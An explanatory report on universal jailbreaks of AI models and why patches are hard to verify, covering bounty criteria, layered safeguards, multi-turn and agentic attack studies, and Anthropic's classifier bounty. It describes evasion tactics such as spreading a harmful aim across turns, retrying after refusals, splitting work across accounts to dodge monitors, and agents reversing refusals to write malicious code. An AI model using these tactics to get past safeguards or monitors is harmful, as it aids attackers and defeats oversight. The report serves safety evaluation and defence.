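# Universal jailbreaks in multi-turn and agentic use, and why their fixes are hard to verify

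## What a universal jailbreak is and what a patch changes

Companies that offer large AI models to the public train the models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also run separate software around the model to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the forbidden help anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in April, defines the term in much the same way. These defences together make up the safeguard stack, and a patch is any change a developer makes to the stack to stop a reported jailbreak.

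A universal jailbreak, as Davies uses the term in *State of Jailbreaks*, is a method that a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate, harmful help through a whole process. His conference talk covers his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. A single harmful answer is usually easy to get but of little use to anyone planning serious harm. Building a weapon or breaking into a network takes many steps, and a person who needs help with the first will probably need help with later ones. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that universal jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". They worried that people without expertise could then carry out scientific work that would otherwise be beyond them.

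Even universal jailbreaks have limited scope. A method that works on every cyber request may fail on biology requests, because developers defend some subjects much more strongly than others. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

Jailbreaks within one subject vary in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about Claude Fable 5, a model the company had to withdraw for part of June, describes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filters would have stopped only out of caution, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic has also drafted a severity rating that includes a score for breadth. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability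 scores zero, and the score rises as a technique covers more targets and types of attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar draft in November 2026. In that draft, a jailbreak gets the top scope score of three if it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

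Both drafts treat a jailbreak's breadth separately from its danger. They give little or no weight to a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools already provide, however many requests it works on.

### Where testers set the bar

AISI's testers found one jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI gave them. This is the strictest reading of "universal", although success on every query was a result, not a stated requirement. OpenAI doesn't report the number of queries, so "every" could mean ten or several hundred.

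Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws, test for universal jailbreaks with a short, fixed list of questions. To win OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), an entrant needed one prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. The prize for that reusable prompt was $25,000, while a team that got all ten answers with several different prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the list to five questions and covered only the Codex desktop app. Anthropic ran a bounty on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Entrants could use any technique against ten queries, and an attempt succeeded only if the model answered all ten in detail.

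FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The domains range from chemical weapons to cyberattacks.

A hypothetical example shows how much results can differ under these bars. Suppose a developer picks five of 20 harmful cyber requests as its bounty questions. Attack A gets full answers to 17 of the 20 but misses one bounty question. Attack B gets full answers to only 12, including all five bounty questions.

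| Bar | Attack A (17 of 20) | Attack B (12 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Every query supplied | Fails | Fails |
| All five bounty questions | Fails | Passes |
| More than 75% of the domain (at least 16 of 20) | Passes | Fails |

Attack A would be more useful to a criminal, but the bounty misses it because of the five questions the developer happened to choose. If the developer had chosen five questions at random, attack A would have succeeded on all of them about 40% of the time. With ten random questions, that chance would have dropped to about 11%.

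The number of attempts a tester allows per request also affects how universal the same attack appears. Suppose attack A's three misses were bad luck, and that it has an independent 85% chance of working on each attempt at any request. It will then work on all 20 requests only about 4% of the time if the tester allows one attempt per request, but about 93% of the time if the tester allows three.

If a patch cuts the number of requests the model answers under attack A from 17 of 20 to 15, the attack is no longer universal by FAR.AI's measure, which requires more than 75%. A developer could then truthfully announce that the universal jailbreak no longer works, even though the model still answers three quarters of the requests.

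### The layers between a request and an answer

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards is a fair guide to how developers layer their defenses. The first layer is refusal training, in which OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to do things like deploy malware or steal credentials. Most people have this layer in mind when they talk about jailbreaking a chatbot.

A two-tier monitor sits around the model. The first tier is a fast classifier that detects whether content relates to cybersecurity. If it does, a second, slower model reasons about where the response falls in a written list of cyber threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This saves computing time because the slower model only checks a fraction of the traffic, but the slower model cannot block anything the classifier fails to flag.

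The next layer applies to accounts rather than text. When an account's use crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI can send it for automated or human review, restrict it, or ban it. The last layer is vetted access, which lets security professionals who prove their identity use cyber capabilities that the monitor withholds from everyone else.

Anthropic's stack has the same components. One difference that users notice is that when a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers the request.

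Because the layers are separate, getting past one doesn't mean getting past them all. Anthropic made this argument to SecurityWeek after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said he had coaxed the model past its refusals, but that its classifiers run independently and would still have been in the way of anything truly dangerous. OpenAI similarly reports that in biology tests on GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model itself to fail, but the reasoning monitor caught the important cases. Both are the developers' own accounts, but the principle is sound, so a jailbreak report is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were on.

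### What a patch can change

Retraining the model is the deepest repair and probably the slowest. The developer adds examples of the attack, with refusal as the right response, and trains a new version of the model. The tests then have to be run again, because retraining could have changed the model's behaviour anywhere. Scores on different tests can also move in opposite directions. On OpenAI's difficult cyber cases from real use, GPT-5.5 complied with policy 92.8% of the time, against 96.4% for the previous model, but it scored very slightly higher on synthetic cases. This compares two different models, not one model before and after a patch, but a developer who looked only at the synthetic cases would have missed the drop.

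Classifiers and monitors are smaller than the main model, and a developer can retrain them without changing it. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in June 2026, training a new classifier within about two and a half weeks of the US government order that took the model offline. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own figures, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

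Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps of such a change in more detail. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts for comments, built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. The update was meant to loosen the filter, and in Anthropic's tests it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Loosening a filter risks a regression, meaning that a jailbreak the old, broad filter stopped by accident may work again. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content, which allows for some misses.

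If a monitor applies a written policy, a developer may be able to edit the policy without retraining the monitor, possibly within hours. The risk is that the edit applies to every conversation at once, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI had outside testers try it under a series of policy configurations, and reports that the later ones held up better against jailbreak strategies the testers had already used.

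Lowering the classifier's threshold is even quicker and needs no new data. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the system steps in when the score passes a threshold set by the developer. Anthropic describes lowering it as widening the safety margin, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. But a lower threshold only helps if the classifier already gives the attack a somewhat high score. If the attack makes a dangerous conversation look entirely ordinary, the developer would have to block a great many ordinary conversations to stop it.

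Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook in a report that lists only the attacks a patch has stopped. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of about a thousand adversarial prompts, pairs each one with a harmless prompt on related material so that testers can measure these refusals too. A patch that made a model refuse everything would get a perfect score on the adversarial prompts and the worst possible score on the harmless ones.

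A developer can act against an account immediately, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who has it. OpenAI admits that such action is coarse and will sometimes affect defenders doing legitimate work. It gives the developer more time to respond, but it depends on records. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it retains data from customers' use of the model for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and act on them.

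Restricting a capability to vetted users takes longer to set up because someone has to check who they are. Until that system exists, it is simpler to withhold the capability from everyone. Fable 5 still redirects questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

People disagree about how quickly a jailbreak can be patched. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reject this argument in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable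 5 classifier gives their view some support, though it dealt with one narrow technique. Anthropic's draft severity rating, however, allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and have no near-term fix. Probably some jailbreaks can be patched quickly and others can't.

### Why a patch is unlike a software fix

A programmer who gets a report of a security flaw in ordinary software can usually reproduce it, find and change the faulty code, and run the same exploit against the new version. If the exploit fails once, it will normally keep failing, and every customer with that version has the same fix. Some bugs appear only intermittently, though, and some patches close one route to a flaw but leave another open. Still, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and there are good reasons to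 believe this.

A model has no faulty line of code for the developer to delete. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and the disposition that a jailbreak exploits may be the same one that makes the model follow instructions well. The developer can train the model further against the behaviour or put a filter in front of the model, but neither removes the defect as deleting a bad line of code would.

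Outputs also vary from run to run. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, reports Microsoft's observation that a prompt which fails once may succeed when repeated or altered. A retest therefore has to measure how often attempts succeed. If a patched system stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That figure overstates the danger for Fable 5, because Anthropic says that what little gets past the new classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and because 100 attempts from one account should attract attention. Still, one failed attempt is very weak evidence that a jailbreak has been fixed, though it would be good evidence that a software patch works.

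A jailbreak can also take any form that language allows, whereas a software exploit usually has to hit a particular flaw in a particular way. Timm and colleagues started with 67 basic techniques and counted more than 100 million valid combinations, not including changes of phrasing. They expected exact copies of well-known public prompts to work poorly, because providers patch those, and found it more productive to keep the underlying idea and reword the prompt. If a developer reruns the reported text after a patch and it fails, the patch may have blocked only that text.

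A model's version number doesn't fully identify the system that is running. Two users of the same model may have different monitors, policies, thresholds and access rights, and each combination is a separate configuration. A fix can therefore exist but go untested. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's finding, but AISI couldn't verify them because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

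Software security practices are still useful for jailbreaks. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre looked at how far those practices carry over in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies saw promise in bug bounties. Reporting a flaw privately and giving the vendor time to fix it works for both software bugs and jailbreaks. The last step, in which someone else confirms the fix, is harder to carry over.

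### Who can look at what

The developer sees more than anyone else, including the model's weights, the monitors and their scores, the thresholds, the traffic and every change to any of them. It also usually chooses the test queries and grades the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to play down what outsiders find, because a successful universal jailbreak is bad publicity. That incentive is real, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave are interested parties too. Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and got only an automated reply.

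AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government institutes that work with OpenAI and Anthropic by voluntary agreement. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the access in 2025 included versions of OpenAI's models without the usual refusals, and the safety monitor's written reasoning. With this kind of access, a tester can see which layer stopped an attack and why. But an institute still tests the system the developer gives it, on the developer's timetable.

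Contracted testers do similar work for a fee, under terms that vary and often stay private. OpenAI authorised outside red-teamers to attack its system in search of weaknesses. They retested GPT-5.5 in its final launch configuration, and OpenAI reports that the safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak the red-teaming campaigns had verified. The public evidence for this result is OpenAI's own summary. Some firms do both contracted and independent work. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI labs and in December launched a public tracker of model risks, which it says it pays for itself and controls editorially.

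Public researchers have the least to work with. Those who join a bounty may learn the questions but not how answers are marked, and OpenAI's rules put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer cyber programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit without such an agreement and publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Even so, a researcher who retries a jailbreak a month later and sees it fail can't tell why from that result alone. The developer may have retrained a classifier, temporarily lowered a threshold, or restricted that researcher's account. It may also have changed nothing, and the next attempt would have worked.

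## Why long conversations and tool use make safeguards harder to hold

Refusal training works best when a request shows its purpose in a single message. In a longer conversation, a user can spread that purpose over many messages that each look harmless. A question about a company's network layout, a request for a short script and a request to fix an error in it could all come from an administrator doing ordinary work, so a monitor that scores each message separately has no reason to flag them. Reading the whole conversation gives a monitor a better chance of detecting the harmful purpose, but the evidence is spread through a long, mostly innocent text, and real administrators have similar conversations.

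A conversation also gives the user feedback. After a refusal, they can rephrase, ask for less, or go back to a point where the model was still helping. The model's earlier answers stay in the conversation and influence its later ones, so once it has helped with three steps, the fourth can look like a continuation of the same task.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on scam phone calls. Models refused the malicious request 84% to 100% of the time when it came in one turn, but only 17% to 32% of the time when an automated system split the same aim into ordinary-looking subtasks spread over several turns.

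### Measurements of long conversations

In 2024, Scale AI had people attack models over several turns, and they succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported success rates in the single digits for automated, single-turn attacks. Because the comparison changed both the type of attacker and the number of turns, it's unclear how much the extra turns contributed.

Conley and Chang (2026) ran a larger comparison for the network company Cisco, reported in *Proprietary Problems*. They tested 15 models from five developers with 2,006 single-turn prompts each. They then ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the same models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows the attack success rates for six of the models.

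| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Single-turn scores can hide differences in how well models resist multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level on single-turn prompts, but over several turns, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

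Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn ones against Nova 2 Lite and the two other Amazon models in the study. Extra turns alone can't explain this, because an attacker can always stop after the first. The two sets of tests must differ in some other way, probably in the attacks they contain, and the same differences may have inflated or reduced the rises for the other models. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal. It's good evidence that single-turn scores don't predict multi-turn ones, but weaker evidence about how much harm each extra turn does.

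They also measure success per attack, but a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, and a real attacker may need only one success. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 11.16% chance of success, five attacks would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because successes are likely to cluster in conversations that are going well for the attacker.

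The tests covered only refusal training, without the rest of the safeguard stack. Even so, the two Grok rows, which show the same model with reasoning mode off and on, show that turning it on halved the multi-turn attack success rate. A tester who checked a patch with reasoning on would have examined a much safer system than the one a customer used with it off.

An overall score can also hide a weakness to one kind of attack. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families. Averaged across the models, the families' success rates ranged only from about 20% to 30%. Within every family, however, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

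### What an agent adds

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. Shahriar and colleagues describe its work as a loop of eight stages: reading the task, looking up information, reasoning, planning, choosing an action, carrying it out, observing the result and reviewing its own work. Some systems skip stages, and others repeat a few of them many times within one task. The agent also has tools and a memory that can last from one session to the next, and it sometimes receives messages from other agents.

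A chatbot's developer mainly has to watch what the user types, but an agent's developer also has to watch the files the agent opens, the web pages it reads, the output of its tools and whatever it stored earlier. Any of these can carry harmful instructions or material into the system. In one attack on memory that Shahriar and colleagues report, the attacker sent only ordinary queries and had no direct access to the memory. The agent saved the malicious material itself and retrieved it later, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

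In a September review, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 attacks and 63 defences. They group attacks that need no inside access to the model by entry point: the user, the planning stage, the tools, the memory or other agents. They count prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, as a jailbreak only if it gets the agent past a safety policy. They leave out injections that merely divert an otherwise permitted task.

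An agent can also do harm without writing anything objectionable. An administrator making a backup and a thief stealing records might run the same command to copy a database. The difference is who owns the database and where the copy goes, and a filter for dangerous language won't find either in the command. The developer needs checks on what the agent is allowed to do as well as on what it writes.

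In a chat, a filter can inspect the answer before the user sees it, and blocking the answer prevents most of the harm. By the time an agent writes its final answer, it may have run programs, changed files and sent data elsewhere. In their experiments, Mia and colleagues found that a low attack success rate on final answers could hide unsafe behaviour in the planning, memory and tool stages. A test that reads only the last message could therefore count a patch as successful when the agent had already done the damage.

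The experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the largest systems. Without added defences, agents built on these models gave harmful help on fewer than 4% of plainly harmful prompts. Nine known jailbreaks succeeded against an undefended agent 34% of the time on average. One defence cut the success rate of three jailbreaks to zero but let another through 66% of the time. Two defences stopped every plainly harmful prompt but also refused every harmless one.

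### Coding and browsing agents

Coding agents make a good test because researchers can check whether a malicious program runs. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents malicious programming tasks in three settings. The agent started with either an empty folder and a written request, a folder containing one unfinished malicious file, or a folder containing a whole malicious project with one function missing. Another model judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful, and the researchers also checked whether the code ran.

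Saha and colleagues tested six models in all three settings. On average, the models produced harmful code for about 54% of the requests in an empty folder, 71% with a single file and 74% with a project. Among the better-defended models, GPT-4.1 changed the most, from 32% to 88% and then 91%. Saha and colleagues think that surrounding code makes the request look like ordinary code completion. The agent also provides less help, since it writes one missing piece and the attacker supplies the rest, but that piece may be the one the attacker couldn't write.

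Far less of the code worked. About 28% of the empty-folder tasks produced malicious code that ran without errors, compared with 4% of the tasks with a single file and 31% of those with a project. The single-file figure is so low partly because the agents often failed to edit the file correctly, a lack of skill that a better model would probably fix. Counting only working programs would therefore make the safeguards look strongest in the single-file setting, even though the agents complied there more often than in an empty folder.

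To isolate the effect of the agent program, the researchers gave seven models openly malicious requests with and without it. The success rate rose for six of them, and the average increase across all seven was 1.6 times. Qwen3-235B's rate rose from 11.25% to 26.25%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34.14% to 15.00%, partly because it stopped to ask questions and the automated test had nobody to answer them.

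Judging from the logs, one reason for the increase seems to be that the agent program automatically told a model to continue after it refused. The model would then reverse its refusal while planning the work. In a chat, a refusal ends the matter unless the user tries again.

The same model can behave differently in different agent programs. GPT-4.1 complied with 15% of the openly malicious requests in one program and about 34% in another. A developer who tests a patch in its own coding tool may learn little about how the model behaves in a customer's tool.

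Browsing agents show a similar gap. A survey by Shahriar and colleagues reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the model controlled a browser, directly asking for the harmful task worked 74% of the time, and a combination of attacks worked every time. In another experiment in the survey, a web agent complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model refused when used on its own.

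These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, although AISI has since found jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that work in agentic tasks. Some of the weakness also seems fairly easy to reduce. Saha and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent to check both the request and the folder for possible harm before starting. Compliance in the project setting fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models they tried and barely changed for the fifth. All the projects were malicious, so the experiment can't show how much legitimate work the instruction would have blocked.

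### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can make a model worse at the task it unlocks. If the model has to decode a disguised question or process pages of distracting text, it may get the answer wrong. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It has given developers some reassurance, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards might be left with a less capable model.

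*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the jailbreak tax at Anthropic, on the company's own Claude models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions, using models from Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to Opus 4.6. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could compare each model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, assuming that a determined attacker would do the same.

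They define the loss as

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Haiku 4.5 averaged 64.6% without the jailbreaks and 39.1% with them, a relative loss of about 39%. Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, averaged 92.4% without them and 87.3% with them, a relative loss of under 6%. Across all five sets of questions, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6.

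Even the 7.7% loss comes mostly from one set of questions, about cloning DNA, where Opus 4.6 dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets it lost between nothing and about 6%. Opus 4.6 loses little overall partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the text, and stronger models are better at decoding it. The strongest attack in the study, an automated method that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only 2% and got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model.

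Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to weaken their best models. Their evidence supports this for question answering, but they studied only one company's models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss in ability includes many attacks that would have failed anyway. Finally, they tested the models on harmless questions, which assumes that a model loses about as much ability on dangerous ones.

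The evidence on agents is mixed. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40.0% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the multiple-choice questions, Opus 4.6 lost 8% to 15%. The jailbreaks had been adapted from single questions, and one designed for agents might reduce the score much less. The test could also overstate an attacker's success, since the agent often stopped disguising its work partway through a task, and a real monitor would have detected that.

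OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a much smaller loss in performance. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This result covers only one jailbreak, but the search that found it was aimed at this kind of use. How much a jailbreak reduces an agent's performance probably depends on how well the attacker has fitted it to the work.

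### What fifty turns cost an attacker

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on a single task. It reasons that serious agentic help with a cyberattack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", and that needing a separate jailbreak for every turn would make the model perform worse and exponentially increase the attacker's effort.

Suppose an attack takes 50 turns, and on each turn the attacker has an independent 90% chance of getting the help they need. The chance that all 50 turns succeed is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With a 99% chance per turn, it would be about 61%. If one refusal ends the attack, a small improvement in the safeguards on each turn can therefore make a large difference to the attacker's overall chance of success.

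If each refusal sends the attacker back to the first turn, the average number of turns needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. With a 90% chance of success on each turn, an attacker would need about 1,930 turns on average to get 50 successes in a row. A 100-turn task would take about 376,000, almost 200 times as many.

But after a refusal, the attacker can usually rephrase the request and try again from the same point. If each attempt has a 90% chance of working, each turn takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so 50 turns take about 56 attempts and 100 turns take about 111. Even if only one attempt in ten worked, 50 turns would take about 500 attempts, which is tedious for a person but easy to automate.

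When an attacker has to find a new jailbreak at every turn, the time needed still rises only in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. If each jailbreak takes an hour to find, a task of 50 turns takes 50 hours and a task of 100 turns takes 100. That may well put off an impatient attacker.

The exponential argument therefore holds only if refusals have a lasting effect on the attacker, most obviously a ban. If each attempt again has a 90% chance of success, but every refusal now carries some risk of a ban that ends the attack for good, the attacker's chance of finishing 50 turns depends heavily on that risk.

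| Chance that a refusal ends the attack | Chance of finishing 50 turns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

A ban has this effect only if the attacker can't continue from a new account. Much of the work in a cyberattack consists of code and notes, which the attacker can keep on their own computer. Someone who loses an account at turn 30 can open another and carry on from there. They would expect five or six refusals over the whole task, so even if every refusal led to a ban, they would need only five or six replacement accounts. The exponential increase in effort returns only if the developer can also recognise a banned attacker's new account or make new accounts hard to get.

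In its argument about biology, OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to slow down an attacker who needs repeated help. Its account enforcement also covers repeated attempts at prohibited cyber work. OpenAI could use this to make a better argument about cyber, but its current one relies on the number of turns alone. How well the better argument would hold in practice depends on how quickly OpenAI acts against accounts and how easily people replace them, and the card gives no figures for either.

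OpenAI's decision to put universal jailbreaks first is still reasonable. The calculations above treat turns as independent, but with a universal jailbreak they are strongly correlated. A method that works at turn 1 will probably work at turn 50, so an attacker who finds one can use it for the whole task.

How effective a patch appears depends on how the test handles refusals. Suppose a patch lowers a jailbreak's success rate from 99% to 90% per turn. If the first refusal ends the run, the share of completed 50-turn tasks falls from 61% to 0.5%. If the attacker can retry freely, the patch makes little difference, raising the average number of attempts needed to complete the task from about 51 to 56. Both results are correct, so a developer who reports either one has to explain what happened after a refusal.

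### What a hundred turns give a defender

Long tasks also give the developer more chances to notice an attack. A monitor with an independent 2% chance of flagging each turn has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one turn in 100, so a monitor that misses almost everything in a single exchange could still be useful against an agent. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for patterns across conversations, which could detect an aim that isn't clear from any single message.

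The 2% is hypothetical, and OpenAI's published figures can't replace it. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Because those cases were chosen for the test and many were borderline, the result doesn't show how likely the system is to flag each turn of a real attack.

Independence between turns is doubtful here as well, because a jailbreak that hides the harmful content from the monitor at turn 1 will probably hide it at turn 100. If the monitor flags 4% of turns in half of all attacks and none in the other half, the average is still 2% per turn, but the chance of catching a 100-turn attack drops from 87% to about 49%. Another thousand turns wouldn't help the monitor catch the attacks it never flags.

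An attacker can also split the work across accounts. If ten accounts take ten turns each, the chance of at least one flag is the same 87%, but each account has only an 18% chance of being flagged. Unless the developer can link the accounts, the attacker can keep using the others after one is flagged.

Harmless sessions trigger flags too. If a monitor wrongly flags one ordinary turn in 1,000, a programmer whose agent takes 100 turns a day has almost a 10% chance of a false flag on any given day. A developer can hardly ban people over a single flag, so an attacker who triggers only one may be able to complete the attack.

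## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the public attempts to break them

A monitor has to stop attacks without blocking much ordinary work. Anthropic hoped its Constitutional Classifiers, whose design it published in early 2025, would do this. Outsiders attacked them in two rounds, first privately and then in public. No one succeeded in the private round, but four participants did in the public one.

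### Training a filter from written rules

The constitution in the name is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules about harmless content limit false alarms, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could flag chemistry in general.

Anthropic gave the rules to a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, and this model wrote questions on each topic along with harmful and harmless answers. The company then varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks, some of them multi-turn, and got harmless questions from contractors. The main advantage of synthetic data is that the company can cover a new danger quickly, without first collecting real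 attacks.

The 2025 design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates the chance that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off, but the user has already seen everything before the cut. Anthropic checked about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and found 117 in which the output classifier fired only after harmful text was visible.

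The main automated test ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the classifiers to refusal training cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, where legitimate users are most likely to run into the classifiers.

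A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 4.4% of the time. Anthropic wrote the prompts in advance, whereas a person would revise them after a refusal. It also aimed them at ten questions about chemical weapons and tuned the classifiers' thresholds on its own collection of jailbreaks.

### The private bounty

Before that test, Anthropic had invited people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of those, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

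Another model graded the answers by comparing each one with a list of points that an unguarded model typically covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

Anthropic describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The company based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against the hours 69 participants reported, so if they exaggerated, the estimate is too high.

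Nine reports came fairly close, succeeding on more than six of the ten questions, although none succeeded on more than five when Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. The nine reports support his objection, since a method that gets answers to seven weapons questions could be valuable to someone who needs those seven.

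Anthropic replies, in effect, that the grading overstated the attackers' success. It says many high-scoring answers were long, general texts that happened to contain the points on the grader's list but would have been little help in building a weapon. The company published two examples that support this, but two aren't enough to establish how many of the nine reports had inflated scores.

The questions also varied widely in difficulty. Attackers got answers to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. When an attack has to succeed on every question, one hard question can decide whether anybody wins.

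One report at first appeared to pass on all ten. Anthropic found that a fault in the software around the classifiers had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The company didn't count the report, because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could exploit a fault in any part of the system. The conclusion that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore applies to the classifiers and not to the whole system the participants were attacking.

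Nor was the prototype a system that Anthropic could have sold. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

Anthropic replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to see how much each layer had contributed. The model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training contributed little, since a model without it gave harmful answers to only 16%. Anthropic thinks that figure is so low because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

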